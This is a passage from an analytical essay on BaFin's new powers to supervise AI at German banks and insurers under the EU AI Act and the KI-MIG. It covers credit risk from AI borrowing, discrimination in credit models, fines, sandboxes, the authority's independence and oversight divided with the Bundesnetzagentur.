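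This may be why Branson is concerned without being alarmed. He said that large institutions had recently lost hundreds of millions in individual cases of private credit, but that these losses did not threaten them, and he did not attribute them to AI. The danger would be greater if many loans failed together, which is plausible when all the borrowers depend on the same forecast. The borrowing also weakens his comparison with the dot-com boom. Many internet start-ups had raised their money by selling shares, so shareholders bore much of the loss. Losses on loans fall on lenders, who may then lend less to everyone else. The interviewer had asked how a correction would affect the real economy, but Branson traced the effects only as far as the banking system.

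Branson's indicator is the quality of credit and how it is changing. A supervisor would look for borrowers who pay late or ask for easier terms, and for lenders who accept weaker safeguards. These signs are hardest to see in private credit, where loans rarely trade and funds largely set the valuations themselves. Branson accepts that BaFin cannot supervise the funds directly, but he wants it to examine their connections to banks and insurers without waiting for new rules, and to ask whether insurers have bought assets they do not understand.

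In December 2025 the Bank of England pointed to the price of credit default swaps on companies that were borrowing to invest in AI. These contracts insure a lender against a borrower's failure to pay. Their prices change daily, but they exist mainly for large borrowers. The Bank later warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", much as Speer had described the industry's ties a year earlier, and thought share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures.

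Its warning supports Branson's view that the boom depends on credit, but it also shows that private credit is only one source of funding. Bonds from the largest cloud companies trade publicly, and banks and insurers can own them directly. A supervisor who looked only at private credit funds would miss these holdings.

BaFin has since identified higher risks at some insurers with large private credit holdings and called for improvements in how they handle outsourcing and conflicts of interest, according to *Bafin gibt Warnsignale bei Private Credit* (Geschwill, 2026), published on 3 December.

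## The EU AI Act, discrimination and room for innovation

AI can also harm the customers of banks and insurers. In July 2025, Branson said that AI could worsen unfair discrimination, according to BaFin's *We want to enable digital progress* (2025). He was speaking at BaFinTech, BaFin's financial technology conference in Berlin.

He mentioned discrimination only briefly, alongside the risks that quantum computers might break encryption and that cryptoassets might unsettle the rest of the financial system. His main message was "We want digital innovation," because, he said, only a competitive financial sector can remain robust. BaFin had also made innovation part of its strategic objectives for 2026 to 2029. His argument about stability does little to address discrimination, since a bank can treat some applicants unfairly and still be profitable and stable.

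Schlüter reports that Branson told the German banking association's panel on AI that supervisors also care about explainable AI, meaning models whose results people can trace back to reasons, and about being able to audit those results. He added that people ultimately decide which data are useful for training. The association only paraphrased these remarks.

The choice of data matters because a model can learn unfairness from its examples. Suppose a bank's loan officers spent years turning down most applicants from one district, whatever their income, and the bank then trains a model on those decisions. The model learns that applicants with that district's postcode were usually refused, and it continues the pattern. If many residents of the district belong to an ethnic minority, the bank may be discriminating against them even though the model has no data on ethnicity. A model can also affect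 more people than a prejudiced loan officer at one branch, because the bank can use it to assess every applicant.

In 2024, BaFin pointed out that Article 10 of the AI Act obliges firms to minimise bias, according to Law360. In May 2026, Julia Wiens, BaFin's executive director for insurance supervision, named unsuitable training data as a cause of discrimination, as Fiedler reports in *KI verlässt das Innovationslabor* (2026).

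### BaFin's new powers

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices, sets strict rules for high-risk systems and requires transparency for some others, such as chatbots. Most other uses face few or no requirements.

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the act, and Germany missed the deadline by almost a year. The act's bans had applied since February 2025, but the campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) said in March 2026 that Germany still could not enforce them effectively because it had no supervisory structure to receive complaints from the public.

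The KI-MIG filled this gap on 29 July 2026. It made BaFin the market surveillance authority for AI that supervised firms offer or use in direct connection with a regulated financial activity, such as lending or insurance. The law, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt as *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), gives BaFin this role even at the large banks that the ECB supervises directly.

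The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for energy, telecoms, post and railways, oversees the AI systems that the law does not assign to another authority. It also coordinates the other authorities and runs a central complaints office, which forwards complaints about a bank's lending system to BaFin. Bundesnetzagentur (2026) calls this a "hybrid approach" that lets companies keep their existing contacts.

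BaFin can inspect a firm's premises or examine an AI system remotely through a programming interface. An appeal does not suspend BaFin's orders, so a bank ordered to stop using a credit model must normally comply while it challenges the decision.

Branson presented the new role as a way to protect people's rights. In the statement Reuters quoted that day, he said people must be able to trust that their fundamental rights are safe when firms use AI. BaFin would ensure, for example, that "everyone has fair access to financial services" and that nobody suffers discrimination because of AI. In his speech a year earlier, he had mentioned discrimination as one of several risks.

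Jens Obermöller, BaFin's director-general for cyber risks and technology, said in an interview on BaFin's website that BaFin would review a sample of the applications that many firms use in particularly relevant areas, but would not monitor every system at every firm. Retail Banker International quotes him as saying, "What the AI Act mandates is not supervision; it is monitoring."

Concentrating on common applications makes sense, because a faulty scoring model does more harm at several hundred banks than at one. But this approach does not allow BaFin to ensure that AI discriminates against no one, as Branson promised it would. BaFin might go years without examining a model that a single bank built for itself. Complaints could draw attention to such a model, but rejected applicants rarely know how the bank treated other people.

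### A chatbot and a credit check

A hypothetical bank with annual turnover of €2 billion shows how the duties differ. It uses a chatbot to answer customers' questions about accounts and loans, and an AI system to check whether loan applicants are creditworthy.

According to Obermöller, BaFin began by monitoring three things:

- **Transparency.** Customers must know that they are dealing with a machine when they use the chatbot. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026, four days after BaFin received its powers.
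- **Banned practices.** The bank must not, for instance, collect and analyse sensitive information about people in a way that could unfairly disadvantage them. It might break this rule if it searched chatbot conversations for signs of illness or divorce and then treated those customers worse in unrelated matters.
- **AI literacy.** BaFin looks at whether firms take measures to improve their employees' understanding of AI. A loan officer, for example, should know what a credit score means and when to doubt it.

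The credit check is a high-risk system, as are the systems insurers use to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. The requirements for such systems cover risk management, data quality, documentation and cybersecurity. A bank that examined its training data properly might discover the problem with the postcode.

These requirements apply only from 2 December 2027, according to usd's *Bafin to Supervise AI in the Financial Sector* (2026). They were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that July through the "Digital Omnibus", *Verordnung (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Branson's promise of fair access therefore depends largely on rules that BaFin cannot yet enforce. Until then, applicants have some protection under equal treatment law, data protection law and ordinary banking supervision.

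Obermöller mentioned a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of annual turnover. According to the law firm Simmons & Simmons in *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026), this maximum applies to banned practices, and breaches of the transparency and high-risk rules carry a lower one. For large companies, the maximum is the fixed amount or the percentage, whichever is higher.

| Breach | BaFin can act from | Maximum fine | Maximum for the invented bank |
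|---|---|---|---|
| Using customers' data in a banned way | 29 July 2026 | €35 million or 7% of turnover | €140 million |
| Not telling customers that the chatbot is a machine | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €60 million |
| Breaking the main high-risk requirements for the credit check | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €60 million |
| Not assessing how the credit check affects fundamental rights | 2 December 2027 | €50,000 | €50,000 |
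| Not explaining the AI's part in a decision to a rejected applicant | 2 December 2027 | €50,000 | €50,000 |

The two smallest fines are for breaching duties closely related to Branson's stated aim of protecting fundamental rights. A €50,000 fine would matter little to a large bank, although BaFin could also order it to comply. AI literacy seems to have no fine of its own, since it appears in neither the German list of offences nor the law firm's summary of the EU fines. Obermöller expects fines to be rare if firms engage early and cooperate, according to Starling Insights' *BaFin Begins Monitoring Firms' Use of AI* (2026).

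### Testing new systems

Obermöller also said that the act leaves "plenty of scope for innovation". He pointed to regulatory sandboxes, in which firms develop and test AI under an authority's guidance, and to tests in real conditions. The KI-MIG requires the Bundesnetzagentur to run at least one sandbox and allows other authorities to run their own.

A firm that has developed a high-risk credit model and wants to test it on real applicants outside a sandbox must first send BaFin a plan. If the firm hears nothing within 30 days, the law treats the plan as approved. The time limit suits Branson's wish for faster approvals, but a test could begin because BaFin was too busy to answer. The AI Act gives applicants some protection against becoming the guinea pigs Branson warned about by requiring their informed consent and a way to reverse the system's decisions.

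BaFin has other ways to hear about new systems early. Fiedler reports that since 2023 BaFin has held an AI roundtable with financial firms, the Bundesbank, the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur.

### Independence from the finance ministry

Katja Langenbucher, a law professor at Goethe University Frankfurt, raised a legal objection before Germany had settled on BaFin. On the SAFE Finance Blog in October 2024, she welcomed the idea of giving the task to the financial supervisor but noted that the AI Act requires an independent authority, which in her view means independent of the government as well as of the firms.

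BaFin answers to the finance ministry, which oversees both the legality and the substance of its work. In May 2022, after the Wirecard scandal, the ministry published principles for working with BaFin that refer to "operational independence", but it kept its oversight. A minister worried about a big lender's competitiveness could, in theory, press BaFin to leave the lender's credit model alone.

German constitutional law provides an argument for keeping the ministry in charge. Voters elect the Bundestag, which chooses the government, and the ministry's control over BaFin links the authority indirectly to voters. Langenbucher acknowledged this argument but recommended an independent unit within BaFin in the short term, and perhaps a separate digital authority later. She noted that German arrangements for data protection supervision and for the Bundesnetzagentur had already proved incompatible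 with European law.

The Weizenbaum-Institut, a Berlin research institute, also argues that EU law requires complete independence for AI supervisors. According to Simmons & Simmons, legal scholars disagree about this, and some think a lower standard is enough.

The government replied only indirectly. In the reasons for its bill, which the Bundestag published, it discussed completely independent supervision of particularly sensitive systems, such as those used in law enforcement, border management and the courts. The KI-MIG creates a chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur to oversee these systems without taking instructions from anyone, but it creates no similar body at BaFin.

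The government's one good argument is that the AI Act makes financial supervisors the usual authority for high-risk AI at financial firms, and the EU is unlikely to have chosen authorities that its own independence rule would exclude. But that rule might still require Germany to make BaFin more independent, as Langenbucher wanted. The new chamber shows that an independent unit inside an existing authority was possible.

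### Divided oversight

The KI-MIG divides oversight of AI even within one bank. If the invented bank also used AI to select job applicants, the Bundesnetzagentur would be responsible for that system, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) explains. A chatbot that answered questions about both loans and job vacancies might concern both BaFin and the Bundesnetzagentur.

Simmons & Simmons point out that the law has no binding procedure for settling disagreements between authorities. Under EU data protection law, by contrast, a European board can resolve disputes between national supervisors.

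Credit scores could produce such a disagreement. Langenbucher noted that credit scoring agencies are outside financial supervision, and the KI-MIG does not assign them to BaFin. If a bank buys scores from an agency, the Bundesnetzagentur would therefore examine the agency's model, and BaFin would examine how the bank uses the scores. The two authorities could disagree about whether the same score is fair.

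The legislator addresses this through coordination. A centre at the Bundesnetzagentur offers expertise and works towards uniform interpretations. A Bundestag committee strengthened this part of the bill by adding a joint committee of federal and state authorities and guidance on how to check AI systems. These measures may prevent many disagreements, but none gives anyone the power to overrule BaFin or the Bundesnetzagentur.

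In *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (2026), the Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft, which represents Germany's banking associations, supported BaFin's role but called the split inefficient. It argued that BaFin should oversee all of the banks' AI systems because banks usually manage all their risks under one framework.

Parliament kept the split. The government had argued that using existing authorities would spare companies duplicate structures. This is a good reason to let BaFin oversee AI in lending, but it does not address the banks' complaint about personnel systems. A better defence is that job applicants deserve the same protection at a bank as at a carmaker, and a single authority can more easily treat both employers alike.

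The banks also found the AI Act extensive and in places overly detailed. But the KI-MIG adds no further substantive duties for companies that provide or use AI, according to Simmons & Simmons. Obermöller responded to worries about duplication by saying that firms could build on existing structures, especially those set up under DORA. BaFin also intends to coordinate its AI checks closely with its ordinary supervision, usd reports.

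### Simpler rules and the first months of enforcement

Branson wants rules that are strict but simple, and the AI Act is not simple. The government acknowledged in its reasons for the KI-MIG that the law would not simplify or repeal any existing rule. Principles-based rules might require lenders to show that their credit decisions are fair and to explain them, but let each bank choose how. The AI Act also prescribes documents and assessments, which a small bank may struggle to produce.

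BaFin did not write the act, and someone had to enforce it. Giving the job to a supervisor that already knows the banks was probably simpler than adding a new one. BaFin also has some control over how much paperwork it requires. Checking samples and accepting existing DORA processes fit Branson's demand for proportionality, provided small banks benefit in practice.

The bill planned 43 posts for the Bundesnetzagentur but gave no corresponding figure for BaFin. Under the bill, BaFin's costs would follow its usual funding rules, which require the supervised firms to pay.

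BaFin does not appear to have announced any fine or order under the AI Act by early December 2026, which is hardly surprising after four months in which the high-risk rules did not yet apply. Companies were still unsure what to do. The industry association Bitkom said in *Ab Sonntag greifen weitere Regeln des AI Acts* (2026) that too many questions remained open when the transparency duties began. At the end of October, IT Finanzmagazin's *BaFin prüft Banken-KI* (2026) reported that many firms had neither a solid foundation nor a suitable strategy for meeting BaFin's requirements.

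The government must evaluate the new structure within three years of the law taking effect, according to the Normenkontrollrat (2026), which reviews the costs of German legislation. By that deadline, in July 2029, BaFin will have been able to enforce the high-risk rules for just over a year and a half.
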